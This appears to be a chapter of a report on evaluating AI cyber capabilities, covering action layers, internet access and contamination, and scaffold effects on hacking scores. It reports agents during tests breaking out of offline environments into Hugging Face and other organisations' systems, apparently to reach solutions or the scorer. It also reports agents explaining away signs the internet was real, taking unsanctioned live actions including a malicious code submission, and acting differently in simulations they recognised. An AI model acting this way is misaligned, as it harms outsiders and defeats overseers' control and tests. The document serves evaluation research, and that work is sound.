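An *action layer* is a set of programs between the model and its low-level tools. The model chooses a broad action, such as "scan this network", and the layer works out and runs the correct commands.

Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built Incalmo, an action layer for simulated multistage attacks on networks of 22 to 50 computers, where the attacker must get into one machine and use it to reach the next. With a plain command line, 47% to 90% of the models' commands had nothing to do with a successful attack, and the models often made mistakes in the rest. Command output also filled up their context. Incalmo offers the model five broad actions, such as scanning a network or copying data out. Ordinary programs carry out these actions, and the model can search a database of what the attack has found so far.

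Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 3 of 40 networks when it had a command line and a prompt written with a security expert's help, and on 37 when it had Incalmo. Success meant capturing at least one important target in at least one of five trials. With Incalmo, the model captured every target on only nine networks. The attacks used only known vulnerabilities, and nobody was defending the networks.

Later models depend less on the Incalmo layer. One of the simulated networks is modeled on the 2017 breach of Equifax, a credit-reporting company. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with only a command line, gave up on this network before finding the target machines, although it captured all the data with Incalmo. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded with only a command line in two of five trials, but it made no real progress without Incalmo on five of the nine networks in that comparison. By 2026, the UK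 AI Security Institute (AISI) had observed Anthropic's Mythos Preview autonomously carrying out multi-stage attacks on other simulated networks.

A layer can also translate a tool's output into something the model can use. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) tested an agent that sets up and runs programs for checking code. The agent succeeded on 89% of 35 tasks when its scaffold condensed long logs into short diagnoses. The same model succeeded on 51%, about 13 fewer tasks, when it received the raw logs. The researchers ran each version only once, but this drop is larger than most of the effects of adding a tool.

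### When the action layer does part of the work

The score of 37 out of 40 could be credited to Incalmo rather than Claude, and further experiments by Singer and colleagues on ten of the networks partly support this. They ran Incalmo with ten models, and each succeeded on six to nine networks. Small models with Incalmo did better than large ones with a command line. On three networks, the researchers also replaced the programs behind the five actions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had up to ten interactions for each action. This version failed on all three, so the programs provided much of the technical skill.

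The model still contributed something, since Caldera, an attack tool with more than 1,000 ready-made actions and no language model, also failed on these networks. But Caldera is a different program from Incalmo. A closer control would keep Incalmo's actions and use a simple script to choose among them. If the script did as well as Claude, the planning would not require a language model.

In another experiment, Singer and colleagues replaced the five broad actions with 19 narrower ready-made ones, such as reading a file. None of the ten models succeeded on any network. Because the software supplied the commands, wrong commands can't fully explain the models' failures. The models apparently also had trouble combining many small steps into a working attack.

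An inability claim about misuse covers any scaffold the threat actor can assemble. It matters little whether the model or a layer such as Incalmo writes the commands, because the harm to the owner of a compromised network is the same. Incalmo's code is public, and a successful attack in the tests cost at most $15 in model fees, well within the $1,000 budget of the data analyst in Goemans and colleagues' scenario. A developer who tests only with a command line has not ruled out that the analyst could attack a network using a layer someone else wrote.

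The most obvious limit of this reply is that the threat actor might not be able to get the layer to work. In its account of the first Incalmo results, Anthropic acknowledged that some of the software was built with the test scenarios in mind and that real networks would require new tools. A skilled team could write them, but the data analyst probably could not. The 37 successes are therefore better evidence about the skilled team than about the analyst, and even for the team, only if the new tools would work as well on real networks as the old ones did in the simulation.

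The reply also fails if the layer works equally well with a model that the threat actor already has. Let m₀ be the best such model. What the new model m adds is

max { f(m, s) : s ∈ S } − max { f(m₀, s) : s ∈ S }

where S is again the set of scaffolds within the threat actor's reach. Suppose Model X solves 24 of its 40 tasks with an action layer, which is above the threshold of 20, and an older public model solves 23. The claim that Model X lacks the capability is false, but the developer could make a different argument, that releasing it adds little to the existing danger. If the older model solves only six tasks, that argument is not available, however much of the work the layer does.

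Finally, some claims are about what a model might do on its own initiative, not what a person might do with it. For these claims, the relevant tools are those the model has in deployment and any it could acquire there. A scaffold that only an outside attacker would supply is irrelevant unless the model could obtain or write one itself.

Despite these limits, a generous action layer is still a reasonable choice for testing an inability claim about misuse. If the layer does more than a threat actor could manage, the score errs on the side of caution, and failure with the layer is stronger evidence of inability than failure with a bare command line. A model may fail at the command line because it plans poorly or because it writes commands badly, and a threat actor might be able to fix the second problem by downloading software. A test in which reliable software carries out every action the model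 chooses already includes that fix.

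## Internet access in dangerous-capability tests

A threat actor who can download software for an agent can usually also let the agent search the internet. Evaluators find internet access harder to provide than a debugger or an action layer. If they leave it out, the score may understate what the model could do for anyone with an ordinary connection. If they allow it, the agent may find the test's answers online or act on other people's computers.

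### What browsing adds

A model may not know about a vulnerability published after its training data was collected. With a browser, an agent attacking a server can check the software's version against public lists of known vulnerabilities, read the manual for an unfamiliar program, or adapt a method from a research paper. It can also download programs. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute gave agents internet access in one set of cyber tests so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's.

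The clearest measurements of the effect come from medical exams rather than tests for dangerous capabilities. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open research agent, on six question sets with and without web search. It also recorded how often the agent opened a page containing both the question and its answer. The table's last column gives these cases as a share of all questions.

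| Question set | Search off | Search on | Gain (points) | Answer found online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.3 | 2.7% |
| MMLU (medical) | 92.0% | 94.9% | 2.9 | 7.7% |
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 14.9 | 24.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 12.2 | 0.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (149 questions) | 15.4% | 24.8% | 9.4 | 2.0% |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0 | 3.0% |

On MedXpertQA, search added 12 points, although the agent found a ready-made answer to fewer than 1% of the questions. Most of that gain probably came from real research, unless the researchers' checks missed many leaked answers. On MedMCQA, whose questions circulate on exam-preparation sites, search added 15 points. The agent found ready-made answers to nearly a quarter of the questions and got about 95% of those right. If it would otherwise have scored 72.5% on these questions, as it did on the whole set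 without search, the leaked answers explain about five of the 15 points.

Wang and colleagues estimate score inflation of up to 4% on Humanity's Last Exam. That figure matches the gap between the score on all 149 questions and the score on those whose search results contained no suspicious link. The comparison assumes that questions with and without such links are equally hard. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could account for at most two percentage points.

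None of these gains carries over directly to a cyber or biology test. Exam questions test knowledge, which a search engine can supply, while an attack on a network also requires many correct actions in a row. Browsing might therefore help less with an attack, or much more if the agent can download a program that carries out most of the steps. Evaluators have to measure the gain on their own tasks.

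### When the test's answers are online

People who solve capture-the-flag challenges often publish their solutions, and an agent that finds one can copy it. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, call this *acquired* contamination, because the agent obtains the answer during the run and not from its training data. Writing new tasks protects against it only until the answers appear online. Cutting off the internet doesn't fully prevent it either, since the answer may be in the test environment, for example in a program's version history. Acquired contamination depends on what the agent does in each run, so test designers cannot guarantee that a test is free of it, and evaluators have to check every run.

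Angulo and colleagues count prior access as contamination only when it lets the system reach the score by some means other than the capability being tested. Suppose a test measures whether a model can attack servers through known vulnerabilities. The model can fairly use a public description of the vulnerability, because the threat actor could find it too. A published solution to the test challenge would be contamination, because no one has published a solution for the real target. If the test measures whether the model can discover new vulnerabilities, the public description is contamination as well.

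### Checking for looked-up answers

Evaluators search the agent's logs for signs that it found the answer online. The simplest method is to look for suspicious web addresses, such as sites that host test datasets. This method was unreliable in Wang and colleagues' experiment. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent scored lower on questions where such addresses appeared than on the others, perhaps because it searched longer when a question was hard.

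A more precise check is to compare the text of the retrieved pages with the reference solution. *Agent2World* (2025) reports such a check on an agent that writes formal models of simulated worlds. In 50 cases across two test sets, no run of ten consecutive words or symbols appeared in both the retrieved pages and the reference solution. This method catches copied code but misses paraphrases. It also can't catch a copied capture-the-flag answer, because that is normally a single string.

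Checking search results for the answer alone produces false alarms, because a short answer such as a date or a name can turn up by coincidence. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports a web search for each of 513 exam questions. The correct answer appeared in the results for 25.3% of the questions, but the results for only 13.8% also contained much of the question's wording.

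A language model can also read the retrieved pages and judge whether they reveal the answer. Wang and colleagues used one and compared its judgments with human labels. On Medbullets, it caught 83.3% of the leaks and raised no false alarms. On MedQA, people checked only the cases it had flagged and confirmed about 95% of them.

Even when a leak is confirmed, the agent may not have needed the leaked answer. Gemini Deep Research, Google's research agent, opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without. Counting those 60 questions as failures would have lowered its score to about 40%.

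A developer may want to discount a high score if the model looked up some of the answers. Suppose Model X, with internet access, solves 22 of 40 tasks, two more than the threshold, and the developer finds from the logs that it looked up the answers to six of those 22. Without those answers it might have solved anywhere from 16 to 22, so the developer cannot use the 16 to claim that the model lacks the capability. The developer could replace the six tasks with unpublished ones of similar difficulty and run the model again. If Model X had solved only 12 tasks with full internet access, looked-up answers would not weaken a claim of inability, because they can only have raised the score.

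### The incidents of summer 2026

Three disclosures in July and August 2026 showed that agents under test could harm outsiders, whether or not the evaluators had meant to give them internet access.

In July, OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of exploiting software flaws, in an environment meant to keep them offline. They got online anyway and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the search for solutions was a main reason for the break-in. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident, 93% were among those 198. Angulo and colleagues report that the independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research concluded that the attack was aimed at the scorer. According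 to both accounts, the agents had also worked out answers in an unintended way.

When a model breaks into a system during a test run, its score is useless as a measure of the intended skill. A developer who discards the score must still count the break-in as evidence when claiming that the model lacks cyber capabilities.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. On 30 July, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The test environment belonged to Irregular, a company that builds cyber evaluations. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had exploited a real website during tests at Irregular,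 after a similar misconfiguration.

Anthropic at first said that its models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. In September, it disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that its first review had missed. After finding it, the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It also revised its explanation, and now thinks that the models acted recklessly to finish the task and tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real. METR has agreed to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks.

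AISI gave its agents internet access deliberately. In late July, the institute ran a cyber challenge 122 times across seven models, with the developers' misuse filters switched off. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project, and a maintainer refused it. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm. It cautions that the events were few and the conditions unusual. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules.

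In the AISI runs, one agent left accounts and other material online, and later agents found and used them. Such attempts are not independent, because a success in a tenth run may depend partly on work done in the first nine. A threat actor who runs many agents could benefit from the same sharing, but an evaluator who reports the result as a single-attempt success rate would overstate how often an agent succeeds without help from earlier runs.

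### What changed in testing

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. The internal ones resumed after a brief pause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the external ones had resumed by 31 August and sets out new rules for partners who test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model. Evaluators should verify this before every evaluation, confirm that each task has a solution, and run a monitor that can end a run in progress. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet, instead of stating that there is none. If an evaluation of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator decide together whether they could reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond what the test allows.

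AISI likewise now requires evaluators to justify internet access, which used to be the default in its cyber ranges, the simulated networks where it tests attacks. It is adding finer network controls there and live monitoring of runs. OpenAI has tightened network isolation and is reviewing how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access.

These rules protect outsiders, but they make scores from offline tests more common. A developer who relies on such a score has to account for what the agent could have found online.

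### Substitutes for the live internet

Evaluators can provide some of what the internet offers without connecting an agent to all of it.

| Substitute | What the agent gets | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated internet | Invented sites and services | Anything its builders did not think to include |
| Cached copy | Stored pages and software | Material outside the copy or newer than it, and services that respond to the user |
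| Allow-list | Live access to approved sites | Help from every other site |
| Supervised access | The live internet, with a person or program that can block actions | Whatever would have followed a blocked action |

A simulation lets the agent attack websites without harming anyone, and lets the evaluator decide which answers are available. But a model may act differently if it recognises the simulation. When Anthropic recreated one of its incidents in a simulation, newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world.

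With a cached copy of web pages, every model sees the same content, and the evaluator can delete published solutions beforehand. But the copy goes out of date, so an agent tested in June with a copy from January cannot read about a vulnerability disclosed in March, while a threat actor can.

An allow-list of reputable sites may still include the answers. Valyu, a commercial research agent that appears to draw on curated sources such as the PubMed index of medical papers, found no answers to the 100 MedQA questions in Wang and colleagues' experiment. But its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

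Each approved service is also a possible way out of the test environment. OpenAI's test environment supplied software through internal copies of public package collections, so that agents would not have to contact the originals. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the service holding these copies became the agents' main route to the internet.

Supervised access comes closest to a threat actor's conditions, though how close depends on how much the supervisor blocks. A cautious alternative is for a person to run each of the agent's searches and paste in the result, as a threat actor could also do for an agent without a browser. Searching by hand is slow, so evaluators could use this method for only a few runs.

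### What the inability claim has to concede

Almost any threat actor can run a model as an agent with a browser, so an offline score leaves part of the elicitation gap unmeasured. The developer can narrow the claim to what the model does without outside information, but the narrower claim is little help in judging what a data analyst with $1,000 and a home internet connection could do with the model. To keep the broader claim, the developer has to estimate how much browsing would add to the score and show that the total stays below the threshold.

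A developer can estimate how much internet access helps a model by running a sample of unpublished tasks both offline and with supervised access. If Model X solves 12 of 40 tasks offline and browsing adds ten percentage points on the sample, the developer should expect it to solve about 16 of the 40 with browsing. The estimate is rough when the sample is small, and it omits any help that the supervisor blocked.

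Blocked runs need the same caution as looked-up answers. Suppose Model X, under supervision, solves 12 of the 40 tasks, fails 20, and is stopped on the other eight because it was about to contact a real system. Counting those eight as failures gives a score of 30%. But the model might have solved some of them if it had continued within the rules, and a threat actor would not have stopped it. If it had solved all eight, its score would be 50%, which is the threshold. The developer would have to re-run those tasks with a simulated version of the system the agent tried to reach, or concede that the test has not ruled the capability out.

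Tests that use a simulated internet, a cached copy or an allow-list are limited by what the evaluator left out. A developer can defend the omission if the threat actor would gain little from the missing material, for instance because the test already supplies the relevant manuals, vulnerability reports and attack programs. This defence is easier to make for known attack methods than for new ones, because an expert can list most of the useful material for a known method in advance, while neither the evaluator nor the attacker knows beforehand which page will help with a new one.

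## Cyber results that later scaffolds overturned

Evaluators seldom learn how much a better scaffold would have raised their scores, but other groups have measured this for several hacking tests by repeating them with better scaffolds. Project Naptime raised the scores on Meta's tests two months after Meta published them. Published scores on InterCode-CTF, another set of hacking challenges, rose from 29% in March 2024 to 95% that December.

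### InterCode-CTF

InterCode-CTF has 100 capture-the-flag challenges from picoCTF, a practice platform at high-school level. They cover topics such as cryptography, forensics and *reverse engineering* (working out what a program does without its source code). The agent works from a command line on an isolated machine. According to *InterCode* (2023), both people and agents usually need trial and error to solve such challenges.

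Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) list the following scores in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*. The last is their own, from work at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities.

| Published | Agent | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 in the original scaffold | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| March 2024 | Gemini 1.0, tested by Google DeepMind | 24 of 81 | 29% |
| September 2024 | EnIGMA | 72 of 100 | 72% |
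| December 2024 | Palisade's ReAct agent with a planning step | 81 of 85 | 95% |

According to Turtayev and colleagues, the Google DeepMind team (Phuong and colleagues) took its 29% result as a sign of low hacking ability. Google's report on the model, *Gemini* (2023), had similarly found that, with a command line, the larger Gemini models solved various entry-level challenges, but all the models struggled with challenges that required longer exploration and planning.

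The percentages are not directly comparable because the groups counted different tasks. Palisade (Turtayev and colleagues) left out 15 tasks, mostly because they depended on websites that no longer worked. EnIGMA would have solved at most 72 of the remaining 85, or 85%, so Palisade's lead could be as small as 10 points instead of 23. EnIGMA's team (Abramovich and colleagues) had credited its score to interactive tools such as a debugger, but Palisade's agent scored higher without being allowed to use any.

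The original scaffold gave the agent ten actions per task, showed it only its last five steps, and cut each output to 500 characters. Turtayev and colleagues saw in the logs that agents often found the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. They gave the agent its full history and up to 3,500 characters of each output, and installed the programs that the model had tried to use. They also switched on *structured output*, an OpenAI feature that makes a model's reply fit a fixed format, so that the scaffold could read every command.

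They then tried several ways of prompting the agent. ReAct solved 71 of the 85 tasks in one attempt. A more elaborate method that explored several lines of attack in parallel solved 62. The final agent was ReAct with 30 turns and one planning step done by a stronger model, o1-preview. It solved 76 tasks in one attempt and 81 in five. The project took five weeks.

### Dividing the gain

The clearest evidence comes from GPT-4o, which Turtayev and colleagues ran in both the original scaffold and the ReAct one. With one ten-turn attempt per task, it solved 26 of the 85 tasks in the original scaffold and 71 with ReAct and the other repairs. Since the model was the same, the scaffold and its tools explain the 45 additional solutions, apart from some variation between runs.

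To find out which parts mattered, the researchers changed the final agent one part at a time, always with five attempts per task.

| Change to the final agent | Tasks solved (of 85) | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | |
| GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o for reasoning and actions | 71 | 10 |
| Original command parsing instead of structured output | 73 | 8 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 | 4 |
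| No planning step | 78 | 3 |
| No added programs | 78 | 3 |
| 10 seconds per command instead of five minutes | 78 | 3 |
| GPT-4o instead of o1-preview for planning | 79 | 2 |

By these figures, the planning prompt accounted for three solved tasks and the added programs for another three. Structured output, which only ensures that the scaffold can read the model's commands, accounted for eight. Differences of two to four tasks could be due to chance, since the agents sometimes solved a task in one attempt and failed it in the next with identical settings.

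The value of extra attempts depended on the scaffold. With the original scaffold, allowing ten attempts instead of one raised the number of tasks GPT-4o solved from 26 to 43. With the final scaffold, allowing five attempts instead of one added only five tasks, because the agent already solved most tasks on the first attempt.

Newer models did not always score higher in the original scaffold. GPT-4o solved 26 tasks, compared with 40 for the older GPT-4 and 49 for o1-preview. An evaluator who used only that scaffold might have concluded that GPT-4o was worse at hacking than GPT-4. With ReAct, GPT-4o solved far more tasks than any of the three models had in the original scaffold.

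The gain can't be fully divided among the individual changes. With GPT-4o doing everything, including the planning, the final agent solved 79 tasks, 36 more than GPT-4o solved in ten attempts in the original scaffold. The separate losses from removing each of the five scaffold and tool changes in the table add up to 21 tasks. Some of the rest must come from changes that Turtayev and colleagues did not test separately, such as the longer history and the ReAct reasoning itself. The effects of the changes also overlap. An agent with 30 turns and five attempts can recover from a few unreadable commands, so removing structured output hurts it less than it would hurt an agent with ten turns and one attempt. Each change's share of the gain therefore depends on the order in which one adds the changes.

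We also can't tell how much of the rise from 29% to 95% came from replacing Gemini 1.0 with OpenAI's models, because none of these experiments tested Gemini 1.0 in the later scaffold.

Memorisation is another possible explanation. In one run, the agent was working on task 16 but used a web address from task 54 and submitted that task's flag. Turtayev and colleagues then asked an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, and it got nine right, though seven of these were probably just easy. Even if the agent had solved all nine tasks, excluding them would leave the final score at about 95% (72 of 76). The check would not detect a model that remembered how to solve a task but not its flag. But GPT-4o had the same memory in both scaffolds, so memorisation alone can't explain why it solved 45 more tasks in one than in the other.

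### Open competitions

Palisade next invited outsiders to build the agents. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two hacking competitions from March 2025 in which AI agents competed with human teams. None of the 20 challenges in the first, *AI vs. Humans*, required agents to connect to another machine. The prize money came to $7,500.

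Palisade chose the difficulty so that its own ReAct agent with planning would solve about half of the 20 challenges. That agent solved 14, while four others solved 19, and the best of those four finished in the top 5% of about 400 registered teams. Palisade entered one of the four, Claude Code, adding only a prompt for this kind of challenge. CAI's developers spent about 500 hours on a custom scaffold for another, while an entrant called Imperturbable spent 17 hours adapting EnIGMA and Claude Code. Since all of these agents missed only one challenge, the contest was too easy to show whether the longer work had produced a stronger agent.

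The gap between 14 and 19 reflects a difference in models as well as scaffolds. Claude Code runs Anthropic's models, and Palisade had built its ReAct agent around OpenAI's.

The second competition, *Cyber Apocalypse*, had 62 challenges, which were more varied. CAI solved 20 and placed 859th of 8,129 registered teams. Palisade's Claude Code agent solved five, and its ReAct agent two. Petrov and Volkov explain that they had not designed their scaffold to work with external machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. CAI might also have scored higher with more time. Its developers, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), report in *CAI* that they stopped their agents after three hours of a contest that ran for several days, when CAI ranked 22nd. The developers sell security services and argue that model vendors play down what their models can do, so they have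 an interest in a strong result.

Competitions can reveal scaffolds that an evaluator would not have thought of, but only if the people who have them take part. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build offensive AI. None accepted, though one it had not invited did enter. Competitions also don't always produce unexpectedly strong results. Anthropic reports that Claude failed in harder ones in 2025, including PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier.

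### Improving an agent for less than $36

An attacker can improve an agent without a contest or much expertise. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) estimated how much an attacker could improve one with eight hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, for less than $36. They used an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, in an existing scaffold for hacking challenges. They assumed the attacker had no outside help and no stronger model to learn from.

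Wei and colleagues divided 90 InterCode-CTF tasks into a development set of 54 and a test set of 36, and tried five methods:

- run the agent again on each task it fails
- allow more steps in each run
- after each failure, have the model rewrite its instructions for the next attempt
- fine-tune the model on its own successful runs from the development set
- have the model redesign the scaffold's sequence of steps and keep the version that scores best on the development set

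The unimproved agent solved 58% of the test tasks in a single attempt. Within the budget, the best method raised that score by more than 40% in relative terms, to at least 81%.

Rewriting the instructions worked best, though simply repeating the attempts worked almost as well. After ten attempts, the agent had failed an average of 6.7 of the 36 tasks with rewritten instructions and 7.3 without them. With rewriting, the number of tasks that failed because the scaffold could not read the model's output fell from 2.9 to 0.2.

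Both methods require a target that allows repeated attempts, such as a copy of a program on the attacker's own computer. A live server may lock an account after several failed attempts. Against a server that does this, the attacker can still give the agent more steps or improve it in advance, but these methods quickly use up the eight hours available. Fine-tuning alone took 7.1 hours, including the runs that supplied the training examples and the final test. Training on only 33 successful runs improved the model, but training on them for too long made its attempts more alike, so repeating them helped less.

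The gains were much smaller on harder tasks. When Wei and colleagues tripled the limit from 10 steps to 30, the average number of tasks solved in one run rose from 17.3 to 20.9 of the 36 InterCode-CTF tasks, but only from 2.0 to 2.5 of the 40 professional-level challenges in Cybench. Improvements that need few resources seem to help most with tasks the model can already nearly solve. The study is therefore better evidence about a score of 58% than about one of 5%. It also leaves out internet access, better tools and human effort, which a real attacker could add.

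Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators raise the number of attempts and steps until the score stops improving, and show that it has stopped.

### From chatbots to agents in RAND's tests

RAND, a research organisation, obtained two very different results from the same challenges within a year. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the first study, a randomised trial with 157 participants that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes its subject as the effect of AI on less skilled attackers. Participants with AI used the leading models of August 2025 as chatbots and had up to eight hours for the harder challenges. The trial found no statistically significant benefit from AI, and hardly anyone solved the harder challenges.

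Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code with two newer models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20 in model fees. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge.

Three things had changed between the studies:

| | Trial | Re-test |
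|---|---|---|
| Model | Leading models of August 2025 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Scaffold | Chatbot | Claude Code, which runs commands itself |
| Human role | Asked for advice and carried out the attack | Gave simple prompts and dealt with processes that hung |

The re-test cannot show how much each change contributed. Running the August 2025 models in Claude Code would isolate the effect of an autonomous agent, and giving new participants Opus 4.6 as a chatbot would isolate the effect of a better model. The effects of the scaffold and the human role are harder to separate, because an agent that runs its own commands takes over most of the person's work.

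That work may well have been the bottleneck in the trial. A novice has to know what to ask, recognise good advice and copy commands correctly. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), which followed participants in a 24-hour university contest, found that the benefit of handing tasks to an AI depended strongly on the user's expertise. The trial measured the combined performance of a person and a chatbot, which can be poor even if the model has the knowledge needed to carry out the attack.

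Some of the re-test's speed may have come from earlier runs. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by using the progress a different model had already made on a target. The researchers stress that nobody was defending the targets. Success in these conditions shows that a novice could attack a vulnerable, unattended system, but not that the attack would get past a security team.

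### How much security scaffolds still add

*Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) tested whether evaluators always need an elaborate hacking scaffold, as these cases might suggest. It used the XBOW benchmark, a set of 104 vulnerable web applications, each with a hidden flag. The researchers ran each of three ordinary coding agents (Codex, OpenCode and Pi) through the whole set twice, all with GPT-5 and a spending limit of $0.75 per challenge. They planted new random flags so that the model could not submit memorised ones.

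Codex solved 70 challenges in each run, while OpenCode solved 57 and 54, and Pi solved 58 and 46. Codex's lead in the first run was statistically significant, but Codex cost about 2.3 times as much as the others, which tended to stop earlier on failed attempts. Codex may have had an advantage because OpenAI builds both it and GPT-5.

Dhakal and colleagues then compared Codex's scores with those published for two systems designed for hacking. MAPTA divides the work among several agents and checks that each attack succeeds. PentestGPT V2 has 38 special tools and a memory, and it searches over possible attacks.

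| Model | Codex, average run | Codex, solved in either of two runs | Specialised system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 77.9% | 76.9% (MAPTA) |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 88.5% | 85.0% (PentestGPT V2) |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% | |

The specialised systems scored 9.6 and 5.2 points higher than an average Codex run with the same model. In both cases, the combined results of two Codex runs were slightly better than the specialised system's. MAPTA also cost less per challenge than Codex, so its design may both save money and raise the score.

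Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 in Codex added 25 points, much more than either specialised system did. The researchers also raised the spending limit to $5, but this explains only a small part of the gain, since GPT-5.5 solved 89 challenges for no more than $0.75 each.

Dhakal and colleagues added two different sets of hacking instructions to Codex's prompt, and each lowered its average score and raised its cost. Evaluators who write a special prompt should therefore also test the scaffold's default prompt.

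The comparison with the specialised systems is approximate, because Dhakal and colleagues took those scores from earlier papers instead of running the systems themselves, and they had to repair about 40 of the 104 applications. Still, the modest differences are consistent with the InterCode-CTF results. Codex already has much of what Palisade had to add to the original InterCode scaffold, such as a longer run and commands the scaffold can reliably read, so a specialised system has less left to fix.

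### Inability claims built on the earlier scores

GPT-4o's first result on InterCode-CTF closely resembles the example of Model X. GPT-4o solved 31% of the tasks, so a developer with a threshold of 50% would have had a margin of 19 points. But better scaffolds could close at least 53 points of the elicitation gap. The claim that the model could not reach the threshold would have been false from the start, even for an attacker with only one attempt, because ReAct was already public and a small team needed just five weeks for the whole project.

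Gemini 1.0 scored 29% in Google DeepMind's test. A claim that it could not solve most of these challenges may have been true, since the later scores came from other models. But the score could not support a general conclusion about the hacking ability of language models at the time, because GPT-4 had already done better in the original scaffold, and it reached 62% with ten attempts.

Google DeepMind later made a more careful judgement in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), which concluded that Gemini 2.0 Flash lacked the skills to give attackers "breakthrough capabilities". The model solved 11 of 50 challenges, and the evaluators used both their own scaffold and one from the company that wrote the challenges. None of the later results overturns this judgement, but the model often failed because it made simple syntax errors or kept trying small variations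 of the same approach. Palisade and Wei and colleagues reduced similar formatting errors with little effort, so a developer who relied on this score would need to show that it stayed low after such fixes.

In Palisade's first competition, the ReAct agent scored 14 out of 20. A developer who relied on that score to claim that a model was below an 80% threshold would have been proved wrong the same weekend by a commercial product with a new prompt. In the second competition, the Claude Code agent scored five out of 62, and much of that failure came from a scaffold that could not work properly with other machines. The score would have looked like strong evidence of inability, but it was weak evidence about the model itself.

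The small budget in Wei and colleagues' study would have been enough to disprove a claim that the Qwen model stays below 75% on these tasks, but only for attackers who can try repeatedly. For targets that allow one attempt, the developer would have to test the agent again after fine-tuning it and redesigning its scaffold.

RAND's trial could have supported the narrow claim that the chatbots of August 2025 did not greatly help novices with these challenges, although a statistically insignificant result does not rule out a real benefit. The re-test does not refute that claim, because it used different models. The trial did not fully test the broader claim that novices could not use those models to solve the harder challenges, because it did not include Claude Code, which Palisade's competitions show was already available when the trial began.

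On the XBOW benchmark, the risk that a later scaffold overturns a claim depends on which ordinary agent the evaluator chose. With GPT-5, Pi averaged 50%, so a developer with a threshold of 70% could have claimed that the model was below it, with a margin of 20 points. MAPTA scored 27 points higher than Pi, which would have refuted that claim. If the attacker could try each target twice, the developer could have found the problem without a security scaffold by running Codex twice, at about $28 a run.

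## How far scores move when only the scaffold changes

Some hacking scores rose in later tests partly because the evaluators had switched to a newer model. Several studies from 2026 avoid this problem by changing the scaffold while keeping the model and tasks the same. The score differences they found range from almost zero to 28 percentage points. Gaps tend to be largest when one scaffold lacks something the model needs, and smallest when researchers compare mature products.

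### A 28-point gap on general-assistant tasks

The 28-point gap comes from GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, with three attempts at each. Starace registered the design and predictions in advance.

One scaffold was plain ReAct. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the model writes a plan in one call, carries it out with tools in another, and in a third judges the answer and can send it back. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a full plan without tools and then follows it in a fresh context. The Level 2 scores below exclude runs that a software defect ended.

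| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 |

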